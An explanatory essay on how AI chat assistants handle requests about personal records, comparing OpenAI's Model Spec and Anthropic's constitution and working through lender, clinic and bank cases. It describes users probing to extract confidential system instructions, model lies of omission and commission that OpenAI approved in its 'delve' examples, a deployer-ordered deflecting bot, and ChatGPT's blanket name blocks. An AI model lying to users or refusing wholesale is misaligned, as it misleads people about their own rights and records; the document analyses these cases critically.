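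The lender could keep the strict check and offer a second route to people who fail it. If that route admitted nine in ten of the 1,485 genuine requesters, only about 149 would remain blocked, fewer than under the light check. But if it also admitted 5% of impostors, about five would get through, and the strict check would have achieved nothing. The gaming company made this mistake when it accepted a forgotten password as an excuse. The second route can be slower or less convenient, but it shouldn't be easier to fool. For example, the lender could send a code to the postal address on file, though this works only if the requester still lives there and nobody else opens the post.

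### Partners, carers and representatives

Maria's former partner may know her date of birth, old addresses, salary and mother's maiden name, and may have a photo of her passport. Security questions therefore give her little protection from the person most likely to impersonate her. Di Martino and colleagues note that someone who lives with the target may also be able to use the target's phone. In the later interviews, one organisation described a divorce in which one spouse misused access requests to try to get the other's data.

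After a separation, Maria needs to be able to replace her old security answers and contact details. The lender should offer this to every customer and handle later requests the same way for everyone, so that nothing identifies the people in danger. It also has to require a strong identity check before making the change, or her former partner could use the process to lock her out.

If a lender alerts a customer whenever someone requests her data, she can stop an impostor before the lender releases anything. But if the alert goes to an inbox she shares with a controlling partner, he learns that she has asked for her file. A vague message such as "Please contact us about your account" reveals less, though she may mistake it for a scam. It is better to ask customers in advance which contact details are private, and to use only those.

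Shared devices cause a similar problem. If a family tablet is still logged in to Maria's account, the lender knows only that somebody logged in earlier. Before the assistant discusses a declined application, the lender should require a fresh login or a code, though a code doesn't help if it appears on the same tablet. Anyone who opens the chat can also read what Maria asked about her application yesterday and the answer she got, so it would be safer to put the answer in a part of the account that requires a new login each time.

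A person may let a carer use their account every day to pay bills without authorising the carer to obtain a complete copy of their file. The lender can't tell from the login which of them is typing. If the carer says they are acting for somebody else, the assistant can explain what proof of authority the lender accepts without saying whether that person is a customer.

A representative's authority also has limits. A solicitor's letter of authority might cover a dispute about a house but not a loan. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare doesn't give access to financial records, but one for property and financial affairs can. If the lender doubts a document, it can usually ask the data subject. If the data subject no longer has the mental capacity to answer, the lender has to check another way, such as by confirming with the Office of the Public Guardian that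 the power is registered.

An assistant shouldn't decide these cases by how convincing someone sounds, because an impostor may have prepared perfect answers and a distressed daughter may have no documents. The assistant can collect any documents, pass them to trained staff, and withhold the file until they decide.

### Requests written or sent with AI

People increasingly use AI to write their access requests, and the ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (11 November 2026) tells organisations how to handle them. A request that AI helped to write is still valid, even if it cites the wrong law.

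The ICO warns that AI can also invent contact details. Maria might ask a chatbot to draft her request and fail to notice that it has added the wrong reply address. Her request is genuine, but if the lender replies to that address, it could send her file to a stranger. The ICO advises organisations to compare the address with their records and to confirm it with the requester if they are unsure.

Fraudsters can use AI to produce false identity documents and letters of authority with less effort than Di Martino's team needed to edit identity cards by hand. The ICO says the lender should directly contact the person the request is about if it suspects that a letter of authority is fake.

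Suspecting that AI wrote a request is not a reason to refuse it. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026), in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, explain that refusing a request as abusive requires objective evidence, such as a pattern of repeated requests. Some requesters feed each reply back into an AI tool, which writes another long letter. Given and Hong (2026), in *No human in the loop?*, suggest that organisations consider speaking to the person to break this cycle. If the lender calls the number it has on file, the call can also help confirm who made the request.

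Identity is less of a problem for freedom of information requests because the answer is public, although a valid request must include the requester's real name. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026, version dated 22 October) accepts requests written with AI. If an authority suspects that a bot is sending requests without human involvement, the guidance refers it to the ordinary rules on valid requests.

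If an AI agent sends Maria's access request through her logged-in account, the lender will probably see the request as coming from her. If a company's agent sends it from the company's own address, the company is acting as her representative and must show that she authorised it. A message from the agent saying that Maria has agreed does not prove that she has, so the lender should confirm it with her through contact details it already holds.

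## Staying silent without lying: what developers tell their models

Until the lender has confirmed who is asking, its assistant has to withhold Maria's information from everyone, including Maria. Whether it does so honestly depends partly on the lender's instructions and partly on the developer, which trains the model to follow written rules about secrecy and truthfulness. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules.

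### Four ways to withhold an answer

Suppose Maria does have a declined application, and someone asks the assistant whether she has one.

| Reply | Possible wording | What Maria would probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I can't say here whether we hold anything about a named person." | Look for another way to find out |
| Evading | "Lots of things affect loan applications. Would you like to see our current rates?" | Ask again, or give up |
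| Misleading by omission | "There are no active applications under that name." | Conclude that the lender has no application from her |
| Stating a falsehood | "We have never had an application under that name." | The same |

The third reply is true, because a declined application is no longer active, but it misleads anyone who misses the word "active". The ICO's reply to suspects who ask for erasure, "There is no information that we are required to erase", works in much the same way.

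An assistant that declines is open about withholding something, so Maria knows her question is still unanswered. The omission and the falsehood are both deceptive because they make her think she has had her answer. An evasion is deceptive only if she doesn't notice the change of subject.

### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. Deployers (which OpenAI calls "developers") and users can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction.

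The root-level privacy rule forbids the model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets the office phone number of Toronto's mayor from the model, which declines to give the mayor's personal number and offers to help the user reach her through official channels. Refusing to give the office number would also break the rules. All the examples involve strangers asking about other people. The rule doesn't mention people asking about themselves, so what Maria may hear about her own file once her identity is verified presumably depends on the lender's instructions to the model.

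A separate root-level rule covers privileged information, which includes the deployer's instructions, the model's hidden reasoning, and private content supplied by a deployer or user, for example in connected files. If nobody has labelled what the model can share, it should lean towards treating the content as confidential. It should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who answers questions using a training manual they have studied, without revealing that the manual exists.

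A deployer can keep secrets under this rule without misleading its customers. In one example, a shop tells its assistant that only staff in the store can approve refunds, and to use empathetic language when it turns people down. The shop lets the assistant share the first instruction but not the second, so the assistant can redirect customers who ask about refunds to the store's staff.

In another OpenAI example, the deployer wants every answer in metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because giving only the kilometres would hide the effect of the instruction. OpenAI waives this requirement if the deployer has explicitly marked its instructions as confidential.

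### The "delve" examples

OpenAI illustrates the secrecy rule with a trivial secret, an instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the model's instructions include that word, "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie, so the model should reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." This is a uniform refusal because the model would give the same reply if its instructions didn't include the word.

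In a harder version, the instruction is marked "strictly confidential" and the user keeps probing. The user asks whether the model recognises the text "Never use the word". A refusal would confirm the guess, because the model would have answered normally if the guess were wrong. OpenAI wants the model to reply that this could be the start of a phrase and ask for more context, and it labels that reply a lie of omission. The user then demands a yes or no on whether the model has seen the text recently. OpenAI's approved answer is "NO", which it labels a lie of commission.

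OpenAI reasons that each refusal reveals very little, but a determined attacker could guess the instructions one word at a time and treat each refusal as confirmation. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. It expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

In another version, the deployer has told the model not to say "delve" but has not marked the instruction as confidential, and the user asks whether the model is allowed to say the word. The model should answer that it isn't. OpenAI counts both refusing to answer and lying as violations in this case.

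Two passages on when the model may lie are not quite consistent. The first allows a lie when nothing else would protect information labelled confidential, or when a user in obvious bad faith is trying to trick the model into revealing its instructions. The second forbids lying to protect instructions that nobody has explicitly marked as confidential. If a user in obvious bad faith tries to trick the model into revealing unmarked instructions, the first passage seems to allow a lie that the second forbids.

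The model has to lie in the "delve" case only because it can't refuse every question of that type. A user could ask "Do you recognise this text?" about any text, and a model that always refused would be useless for a lot of ordinary work. The lender's problem is easier because its assistant can refuse all questions about a named person's records, so it should never have to choose between lying and revealing something.

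The assistant might still lie to Maria. The lies OpenAI approves in its examples protect instructions or dangerous chemistry, not records about the person asking. But privileged information includes private content from the deployer, and OpenAI tells the model to "answer as if it did not know the information" if it can't give a straight answer without breaking a higher rule. A model could apply that to customer records marked strictly confidential and tell Maria that it has no information about her. OpenAI doesn't recommend this, but its wording doesn't rule it out, so the lender should instruct its assistant never to deny holding a record.

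Deployers can also order some lies directly, because "Do not lie" is only a user-level rule. In OpenAI's example, a company builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect or say it doesn't know if users ask whether it is based on that model. Fred replies, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI counts this as correct but warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. A higher-ranking rule also requires the model to operate within the law, which would probably prevent the lender from having its assistant deny holding Maria's data after she had proved who she was.

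When local law makes the model leave something out, the model must tell the user what type of information it has removed and why. This makes sense if a government is censoring the news, but it could badly damage a criminal investigation that the law is protecting, because the notice itself would alert the suspect.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to prevent the exposure of private personal information.

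Privacy protection therefore remains near the top of the hierarchy. It is less clear whether the "delve" examples and the last-resort lie are still in the Model Spec. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the one from August, mentions neither. The October 2025 passages are good evidence of how OpenAI reasoned about lying, but a deployer should check the current wording before relying on them.

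A new root-level rule limits such lies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must not hide or falsify relevant information to escape oversight by people with the authority to monitor and correct it. Even if it may still lie to a user who is probing for secrets, it should tell its overseers the truth about what it did.

The new version also covers memories of past conversations, which some assistants store and use later. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. If Maria asks such an assistant to forget her debts, it can't reply "I've deleted that" just to reassure her. It must also distinguish what she told it from what it inferred, and answer fully and correctly if she asks how it used what it remembers.

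Other people are not entitled to the same openness. In one of Cornelißen's examples, a user tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Leaving it out doesn't deceive the colleagues, because they haven't asked about it and have no reason to expect the message to mention it.

What the model should do is less clear if a memory and a confidential instruction both shaped its reply, since a full explanation could expose the instruction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

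Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. The rules show what OpenAI intends, which may differ from how ChatGPT has behaved.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves, although Claude's replies might not always live up to it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more emphasis on Claude's character. But the constitution also includes some protections for users that a deployer can't remove.

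Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone. Anthropic stops just short of making this an absolute rule, but it doesn't permit lying to protect a deployer's instructions, even as a last resort. Claude also shouldn't mislead people with technically true statements, such as "There are no active applications under that name." It can decline to answer, as long as it does so openly.

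Deployers can tell Claude to keep their instructions confidential and not to reveal which AI model their product uses. They can also give it a different name and personality. But Claude shouldn't deny being Claude, or claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks. If an assistant named Fred ran on Claude, it could decline to say which model it used, but it shouldn't pretend not to know.

Deployers can limit how much Claude helps users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude must refuse to help with clearly illegal actions against users, including privacy violations and breaches of consumer protection law. It must also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't tell them why, so that they can seek help elsewhere.

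The lender's assistant could meet that last requirement by telling everyone, "I can't help with questions about what we hold on a named person." That reveals nothing about Maria, but it may not help her much. Someone whose recipe app won't discuss sport can easily find another website, whereas no other lender has Maria's file. She needs to know how to get an answer from this lender, and Claude's duty to tell her what it can't help with doesn't clearly require it to explain how.

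### Whether a deployer can hide the legal route

Suppose the lender marks its instructions as strictly confidential and tells its assistant not to mention access requests or complaints. Maria then asks how she can find out what information the lender holds about her.

| What the texts provide | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model tell her that it can't help? | Normally, but a confidentiality label can weaken this duty | Yes, whatever the deployer wants |
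| Must it name the legal route if the deployer forbids it? | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| May it tell her that no such route exists? | The rule against lying gives way to an explicit instruction, but the model must still obey the law | No |

The rest is inference. A confidentiality label protects the lender's instructions, but Maria's right of access is in published law, so the assistant could tell her about it without revealing anything the lender wrote. The label alone shouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning the right. But the order not to mention access requests restricts topics, which both developers generally let deployers do.

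OpenAI's legal rule outranks that order, but it may not help Maria much. The law doesn't usually require the chat assistant itself to explain her rights. The lender might be meeting its duties through its privacy notice and its staff, and the model has no way to check. A model following the October 2025 rules might therefore obey the lender, and might not even tell Maria that it was holding something back. The new version could change this, because OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, such as this one.

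Claude would at least have to tell Maria that it couldn't help. Whether it should also name the route depends on why the lender wants to hide it. If the lender is trying to prevent access requests altogether, there is a good case that Claude's silence would work against Maria's basic interests. That case is much weaker if the lender only wants its staff to explain the process by phone.

Neither developer clearly guarantees that Maria will hear about the route, so the lender should put it in the assistant's instructions.

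### Whether a protective lie can be justified

The lender can refuse everyone, so it has little need to lie. A domestic violence charity could face a harder case. Suppose a violent man asks its assistant whether his wife is a client. The assistant has already told him truthfully that two other women aren't clients, so a refusal now would suggest that his wife is. The argument for lying to him has five premises:

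1. He has no right to know, and a truthful answer could put his wife in serious danger.
2. A refusal would reveal the answer too.
3. No other honest reply would protect her.
4. He would probably believe a denial, and the denial would not do more harm to other people than it prevents.
5. It is permissible to lie to someone to stop them from doing serious harm.

If all five are true, the assistant may tell him that she isn't a client.

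Many people would accept the fifth premise, although Kant rejected it even when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. The third also seems right at this point in the conversation, because suddenly passing him to a staff member would reveal as much as refusing. But the second is true only because the assistant answered questions about the other two women instead of refusing every time.

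The fourth premise is the weakest because the assistant, unlike someone who answers the door to a murderer, can't see who is asking. The wife herself might have typed the question to check whether the charity had received her referral. If the assistant tells her she isn't a client, she may not contact the charity again.

In the earlier identity-check example, one request in 100 came from an impostor. If all the requests were about people who had a record, an assistant that lied to everyone it couldn't identify would deceive 99 genuine people for each impostor. The lies would also stop fooling the violent man once he learned about the policy.

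The fourth premise is more plausible for the secrets in OpenAI's examples, since users rarely have a legal right to know whether a chatbot avoids the word "delve". It is less plausible if a lender puts its scoring rules in the assistant's instructions, because a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation based on those rules.

A false "we hold nothing" also defeats the right of access more completely than silence does. After a refusal, a person still knows that the question is open, so she can make a formal request and complain if the lender doesn't answer it. She has no reason to do either if a false denial makes her think she has her answer, and a regulator is unlikely to find the mistake if she never complains.

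Maria knows that she applied for a loan, so she might doubt a denial that her file exists, or assume that the lender had deleted it. The lie would do more harm to somebody who only suspects that a record exists, such as a fraud marker or an application that a former partner made in their name. They would stop looking, and the record could go on damaging their credit.

Silence can also make people give up, especially if the assistant doesn't tell them where else to ask. The lender could therefore offer a formal request form with an honest refusal. Adding the same form to a lie, as in "We have no record of her, but anyone can make a formal request here," would help people who doubted the denial, but those who believed it would have little reason to use the form.

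Even the UK law that lets the police withhold confirmation from a suspect doesn't give them permission to claim that they hold nothing.

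## When to refuse, when to redirect and when to disclose

An assistant that never lies can disclose everything, disclose part, redirect, refuse to confirm or deny, or pass the matter to a person or an independent reviewer. Answering six questions in order usually shows which of these is right.

| Question | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the user asking something general, or about a record? | General: answer fully, whoever is asking. A record: go on. |
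| 2. Whose record do they say it is? | Their own, or that of someone they represent: go on. Someone else's: refuse to confirm or deny, and explain how an authorised person can ask. |
| 3. Would the mere existence of this kind of record reveal something sensitive? | No: confirm that the organisation keeps such records and protect only the contents. Yes: leave its existence open. Either way, go on. |
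| 4. Has the user proved their identity or authority? | No: redirect, and log the request if it is already valid. Yes: go on. |
| 5. Which right are they using? | Access: prepare a copy. Explanation: find the recorded reasons. Contest: transfer to a person who can change the decision. |
| 6. Does a law require or allow silence about any of it? | No: disclose in full. Yes: disclose the rest, and let trained staff decide what to say about the protected part. If the person disputes a claim of secrecy, a regulator or court reviews it. |

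The assistant can answer the first four questions without opening anyone's record, so no record can affect its reply until it has identified the person asking.

Knowing a person well doesn't give someone authority to act for them. In an example from the ICO's *Right of access* (2025), a daughter has accompanied her elderly mother to a building society for years. The staff know her, but she still needs her mother's written authority to request her mother's data. Without it, the building society can't comply, though it should tell her why.

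The third question is always about a kind of record, not one person's record. A water company supplies nearly every home in its area, so its assistant can tell anyone that each property it supplies has an account, and only needs to keep the bills private.

The fifth question matters because a request that should get a neither-confirm-nor-deny response under freedom of information law can deserve an answer as a private access request, as in Armstrong's case. The ICO quotes a similar 2021 ruling, in which the First-tier Tribunal said the UK's benefits department should have neither confirmed nor denied holding information about its alleged surveillance of the man who asked.

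Some messages exercise two rights at once. If Maria writes "send me everything you have on me, then delete it", the lender has to make the copy before it deletes anything.

The sixth question creates a leak, because most verified customers get a complete answer and an unexplained gap stands out. One remedy is to put the same sentence in every reply to an access request, including the complete ones: "The law sometimes lets us withhold information without saying so, and you can complain to the Information Commissioner if you think we have got this wrong." That is true for everyone and doesn't reveal whether anything was withheld. The ICO already tells the public that organisations don't always have to say whether they hold something.

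### Questions anyone may ask

The assistant should tell anyone, in general terms, how the lender makes decisions, as well as what kinds of data it collects, how to request their own data, and how to complain. To check that a question is general, the lender can ask whether the answer would change if it deleted one person's file. "How long do you keep declined applications?" passes. "How many people in this town did you turn down last month?" fails, because Maria's file affects the total.

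Some questions are harder to classify. "Would you lend to someone who earns £41,000 and has moved four times in two years?" sounds like a question about Maria. The assistant can safely answer it from the lender's published criteria, but not by looking up what happened to similar applicants.

Refusing to answer general questions protects nobody, because organisations already have to publish a privacy notice. The ICO points out that most of the notice's contents match the extra information people receive with a copy of their data. An assistant can therefore tell a stranger much of what an access request would produce, such as why the lender uses personal data and how long it keeps it.

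General answers may matter most to people who are afraid to ask anything specific. A woman who lives with a violent partner might want to know whether the lender would post its reply to her home, and the assistant can tell her without learning her name.

Fraudsters can also use general answers, for example to learn which identity documents the lender accepts. But genuine requesters need that information to supply the right documents. The lender can still withhold how its staff spot forgeries.

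### Why redirecting is a sensible default

When someone asks about a sensitive record and hasn't proved who they are, the assistant should normally redirect them. This is the right default if the record's existence can be sensitive, an open chat can't establish identity, the law allows a proportionate identity check, and the lender has a verified channel that works. Under those conditions, a redirect delays Maria briefly and reveals nothing to a stranger.

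The ICO's starting point is that an organisation can usually confirm in general terms that it processes a person's data, and must confirm or deny holding a specific item unless an exemption applies. A cautious deployer may still be tempted to treat the existence of every record as sensitive, as it clearly is for declined loans and medical treatment. Under the ICO's approach, the assistant's refusal to confirm or deny in the chat is only temporary, until the lender has checked who is asking.

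An open chat can't establish identity, but many assistants run inside an app where the customer has just logged in. Sending that customer away to fill in a form needlessly obstructs them. The ICO gives the example of an employer that normally asks for a utility bill. Demanding one from a current employee would be unreasonable when the person handling the request knows them and has already discussed the request with them by phone.

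The law does allow identity checks, and they can be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. In another ICO example, a GP practice receives a request from someone who gives only a former patient's name. The practice can ask for a birth certificate, because sending health records to the wrong person could be very damaging. An organisation could abuse this by asking late, because the month for replying doesn't start until the requester supplies the proof. A lender that took three weeks to ask would gain three weeks. The ICO expects organisations to ask as soon as possible, and an assistant can ask at once.

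The channel the assistant sends users to is probably the most common point of failure, because it depends on staff and systems the assistant can't see. The first problem Lauradoux and Santos list with the right of access is that organisations weren't prepared to answer requests. A login page may exclude rejected applicants, a form may require a driving licence from someone who doesn't drive, or a phone recording may send callers back to the chat.

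Small losses at each step of a redirect add up. Suppose 90% of people find the form, 90% of those complete it, 85% of those pass the identity check, and 90% of those get a reply on time. Only 62% of the people entitled to an answer would get one on time. For the other 38%, the redirect is in effect a refusal, even though anyone reading the chat logs would see a polite and helpful reply.

Even a regulator can give mixed messages about how to make an access request. In May 2024 someone pointed out to the ICO that its website accepts requests over social media, but one of its case officers had reportedly called chat "often not the most appropriate or effective way" to make one. The officer may have been right that chat is inconvenient, but a request made that way is still valid.

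If the channel is broken, the assistant should take Maria's request itself and have a member of staff contact her. Under the ICO's guidance, an organisation must offer another method to anyone who can't or doesn't want to use its online portal. The assistant still shouldn't disclose her record in an open chat, since her former partner could be typing.

The lender also has a bad reason to prefer redirects, since it has less work when people give up. It can't justify redirecting people by default unless it finds out what happens to them afterward.

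### A redirect that works

A UK lender could give this reply to everyone who asks about a named person:

> I can't say in this chat whether we hold anything about a named person, and I'd give the same answer about any name. By law, you can ask for a copy of any personal data we hold about you. If a computer made an important decision about you, you can also ask how it was reached and have a person review it. You don't need an account with us. Are you asking for your own data? If so, I can record your request now, or you can use the form below, phone us or write to us. We'll tell you today what proof of identity we need. We must reply within one month of receiving that proof, or within three months if your request is complex. If you're asking for someone else, we'll need their written authority. If you're unhappy with how we handle this, you can complain to us or to the Information Commissioner's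 Office.

The wording avoids "your file", "your application" and "this account" because each suggests that a record exists. The links, the delay before the reply and any offer to connect the user with a human must also be the same for every name.

If the user says yes, the assistant logs their name, contact details, the date and the words they used, and gives them a reference number, even if there is nothing on file about them. If the user's first message makes clear that they want their own data, the assistant should log the request without asking the question.

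This is a long reply for a chat window. The lender could move the deadline and the complaint details to the second message, but then people who never answer the question wouldn't see them.

### What a refusal notice must contain

The lender hasn't decided anything yet, so the redirect is not a formal refusal. If it later refuses some or all of Maria's access request, it must send her a notice. According to the ICO's *A guide to subject access*, the notice must give the reasons and tell her that she can complain to the lender or the ICO, or go to court. Since 19 June 2026, the lender has also needed a process for handling such complaints, under requirements described in ICO guidance (2026).

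"We can't share this for data protection reasons" would probably not be a sufficient explanation, because it gives Maria nothing to challenge. However, the ICO's *Exemptions* allows the lender to give more general reasons if naming the exemption would defeat its purpose. For exemptions that depend on harm, the lender should keep its own record of what the harm would be, how disclosure would cause it, and why the risk is real.

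The ICO also forbids applying exemptions routinely, so a lender can't just instruct its assistant to withhold anything that mentions fraud. Trained staff have to decide whether an exemption applies, and the assistant can deliver their notice through Maria's verified channel without adding reasons of its own.

When a public authority refuses under freedom of information law to confirm or deny that it holds information, its notice must say so, name the exemption and explain why it applies. If the exemption is qualified, the notice must also explain how the authority weighed the public interest. The authority can leave out any explanation that would itself reveal whether it holds the information.

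### Maria, her former partner and the script

All three askers send the same line in an open chat, so all three get the redirect above.

Maria replies on 1 March that she wants her own data, and the lender asks for proof of identity the same day. She sends it on 4 March, so the lender has until 4 April to answer. She gets a copy of her file and the recorded reasons, and can then dispute the incorrect income figure.

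If Maria's former partner admits that he is asking about someone else, the lender asks for her written authority. If he pretends to be Maria, he learns nothing from the chat and then has to get past the identity check. Logging in to his own account doesn't help him, because it proves only his own identity, which gives him no right to her record.

The script gets 10,000 identical replies, which reveal nothing about anyone. But it could answer "yes" to the offer to record a request 10,000 times and bury the real requests. The lender can ask each requester to confirm a contact detail, for example by clicking a link in an email, before staff start work. The ICO considers it generally reasonable to close a request after a month if the person doesn't respond when asked to clarify it, and a similar rule would suit requests that nobody confirms. The lender can also limit how many messages one source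 sends, as long as the limit doesn't depend on the names in them.

### An addiction clinic

US addiction clinics have a stricter duty than the lender. The eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a section of the federal rules known as 42 CFR Part 2, covers facilities publicly known to provide only addiction services. Such a clinic may acknowledge that a named person is a patient only with that patient's written consent or an authorising court order. This applies even if whoever is asking already knows, works for the police or has a subpoena, so the assistant's reply shouldn't change if they say they drove the person there that morning.

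The rule also provides a refusal that the clinic can give to everyone. The clinic may give people a copy of the regulations and tell them that these restrict the disclosure of addiction treatment records, but not that they restrict a particular patient's records. It can therefore lawfully say "Federal rules limit what we can disclose about treatment records" but not "Federal rules stop me discussing Daniel's records". A model that personalizes its replies could easily use the second wording.

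The rule doesn't expressly forbid truthfully saying that somebody is *not* a patient, but the assistant should avoid saying that too, so that it gives the same refusal whether or not the person is a patient.

In the decision procedure, the clinic's answer to the third question is always yes, so every unverified user gets the same redirect. Daniel can have his own records once he has proved who he is. The clinic needs to take care with that check, because a text message reading "Your code from Hillside Addiction Clinic" would reveal his treatment to anyone who saw his phone.

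A general hospital has more freedom and may acknowledge that somebody is there if this doesn't reveal an addiction. But if its assistant names the ward for most patients but not for those in the detox unit, the omission reveals why they are there. The assistant should leave out the ward for everybody.

### A frozen bank account

A verified bank customer asks the assistant why his account is frozen. He is asking about himself, so he would normally get an answer. But the bank may have frozen the account because it suspects money laundering. In UK law, warning him about a suspicion report can be a crime called tipping off. The European Union's *Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), an article in a regulation that applies from July 2027, bans a bank from telling customers that it has assessed transactions for such reporting or passed on information about them.

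If an assistant withholds only one reason, users can infer that reason when it gives them none. Suppose a bank has 1,000 frozen accounts: 600 because the customer mistyped a password too often, 350 for other harmless reasons, and 50 because of suspected laundering. If the assistant explains every freeze except those for suspected laundering, a customer who gets no explanation knows what the bank suspects. If it explains only the password lockouts, 50 of the 400 unexplained freezes, or 12.5%, involve suspected laundering. Explaining the lockouts tells the other customers nothing new, because a customer who hasn't mistyped a password can already rule that reason out.

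The assistant can therefore tell customers that it can't explain why an account is frozen, except for password lockouts, and pass them all to the same team. It shouldn't invent a harmless cause such as a technical fault. This is easier if the assistant has no access to suspicion reports.

The customer can still make an access request, and the bank can't refuse all of it. In its guidance for the UK financial industry, the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG, 2026) tells firms to consider each request on its own merits. Firms can withhold data only to the extent that disclosing it would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime, or the pursuit of offenders. In a similar ICO example, a bank withholds information about a fraud investigation but supplies the customer's account details and transactions.

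The need for secrecy can also end. NatWest froze a Mr Lonsdale's accounts in December 2017 after reporting him to the National Crime Agency. It later reopened them, then gave him notice that it would close them. Allen & Overy's *Bank ordered to disclose suspicious activity reports to customer* describes how the High Court rejected the bank's arguments about tipping off and harm to an investigation, and ordered it to disclose the reports. The court also held that such reports may be personal data, which a customer might be able to get through an access request, according to Kingsley Napley's *Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports may not amount to Tipping-off* (2018). Banks therefore need someone to review old refusals.

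Banks call a suspicious activity report a "SAR", and privacy staff use the same abbreviation for a subject access request. An assistant that tells a customer "we're processing your SAR" may be confirming only that he asked for his data, but he could reasonably take it as a tip-off.

### A file about two people

Suppose Maria's file also contains a note of a phone call in which her former partner told the lender that she had lost her job. The note is about him as well as her.

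The ICO sets out three steps for such cases. The lender first considers whether it can give Maria her data without identifying him. Removing his name may not be enough, because she could guess who called. The ICO gives a similar example of a noise complaint, where one neighbour would recognise the other even without a name.

The lender should next consider whether he has consented. It doesn't have to ask him, and here it shouldn't, because asking would reveal to him that Maria has requested her file.

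The remaining question is whether it is reasonable to disclose the note without his consent. He may have expected the lender to keep the call confidential. But the claim may be why Maria didn't get the loan, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know about it. The lender could probably tell her, without naming him, that someone reported on a certain date that she was out of work. A trained person should make that decision, and the assistant can give her the rest of the file in the meantime.

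Her wording could change the answer. If Maria asks, "Did my ex phone you about me?", either a "yes" or a "no" would disclose something about him. The ICO accepts that an organisation can refuse to confirm or deny to protect another person's data, so the lender might have to refuse here even though it knows who she is.

### An emergency

The assistant has to check for immediate danger before it starts on the six questions. If a woman tells the addiction clinic's assistant that her brother has collapsed and asks what the clinic has prescribed him, the questions would lead to a redirect with a one-month deadline, which would be useless in an emergency.

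The assistant should tell her to call 911, explain what to do for a suspected overdose, and connect her to the clinician on call. It would do the same for any name, so none of this reveals whether her brother is a patient. It can also take down what she knows and pass it on, because the confidentiality rule restricts what the clinic discloses but lets the clinic receive information.

Another section of 42 CFR Part 2 lets the clinic give patient information to medical personnel in a genuine emergency when it can't get the patient's consent beforehand. The clinician can look up the hospital's number, call the doctors treating him and give them the prescription details. The assistant then doesn't have to reveal anything in the chat, where a violent former partner could have typed the same message.

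The clinician on call may not pick up, so the instruction to call 911 has to come first.

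## How deployed services have handled the conflict

OpenAI has sometimes responded to complaints about what ChatGPT wrote about people by blocking it from producing their names. This is much cruder than working through the six questions above.

### Blocking a name

Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the chat whenever they mentioned "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported tests in which the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. If one of these names came up anywhere in the conversation, the user got the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and had to start a new chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left failed too, so the block apparently covered ChatGPT's output as well as what users typed.

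By the Tuesday, OpenAI had unblocked the name David Mayer. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* listed the names that still caused an error: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and Brian Hood.

Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. In 2023 it invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, citing a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. It also made false statements about Hood, an Australian mayor. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had apparently asked OpenAI to delete his data. The article describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

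The block gave Turley some protection, because nobody could get the false story by asking ChatGPT about him by name. But it also stopped him from checking whether ChatGPT would still produce it. He told 404 Media that he didn't know why his name caused an error, and that "ChatGPT never reached out to me."

Everyone who shared one of these names was blocked too. Techdirt's best guess is that the David Mayer behind the block was a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant using the same name. If so, OpenAI repeated the watch lists' mistake of treating everyone with the name as one person. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name "David Mayer"* describes a user who renamed themselves David Mayer and found that ChatGPT wouldn't acknowledge them. A teacher who pasted in a class list with a David Mayer on it would presumably have lost the chat.

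The blocks were also easy to detect, like the name-specific refusals that Liu and colleagues trained. 404 Media considered whether a copyright lawsuit explained them, since the *New York Times* cites work by both professors in its case against OpenAI, but none of the other cited writers' names it tried caused an error. A block is awkward for somebody trying to escape a false accusation, because it makes people wonder what the company is hiding. Reddit users had already started five conspiracy threads about David Mayer.

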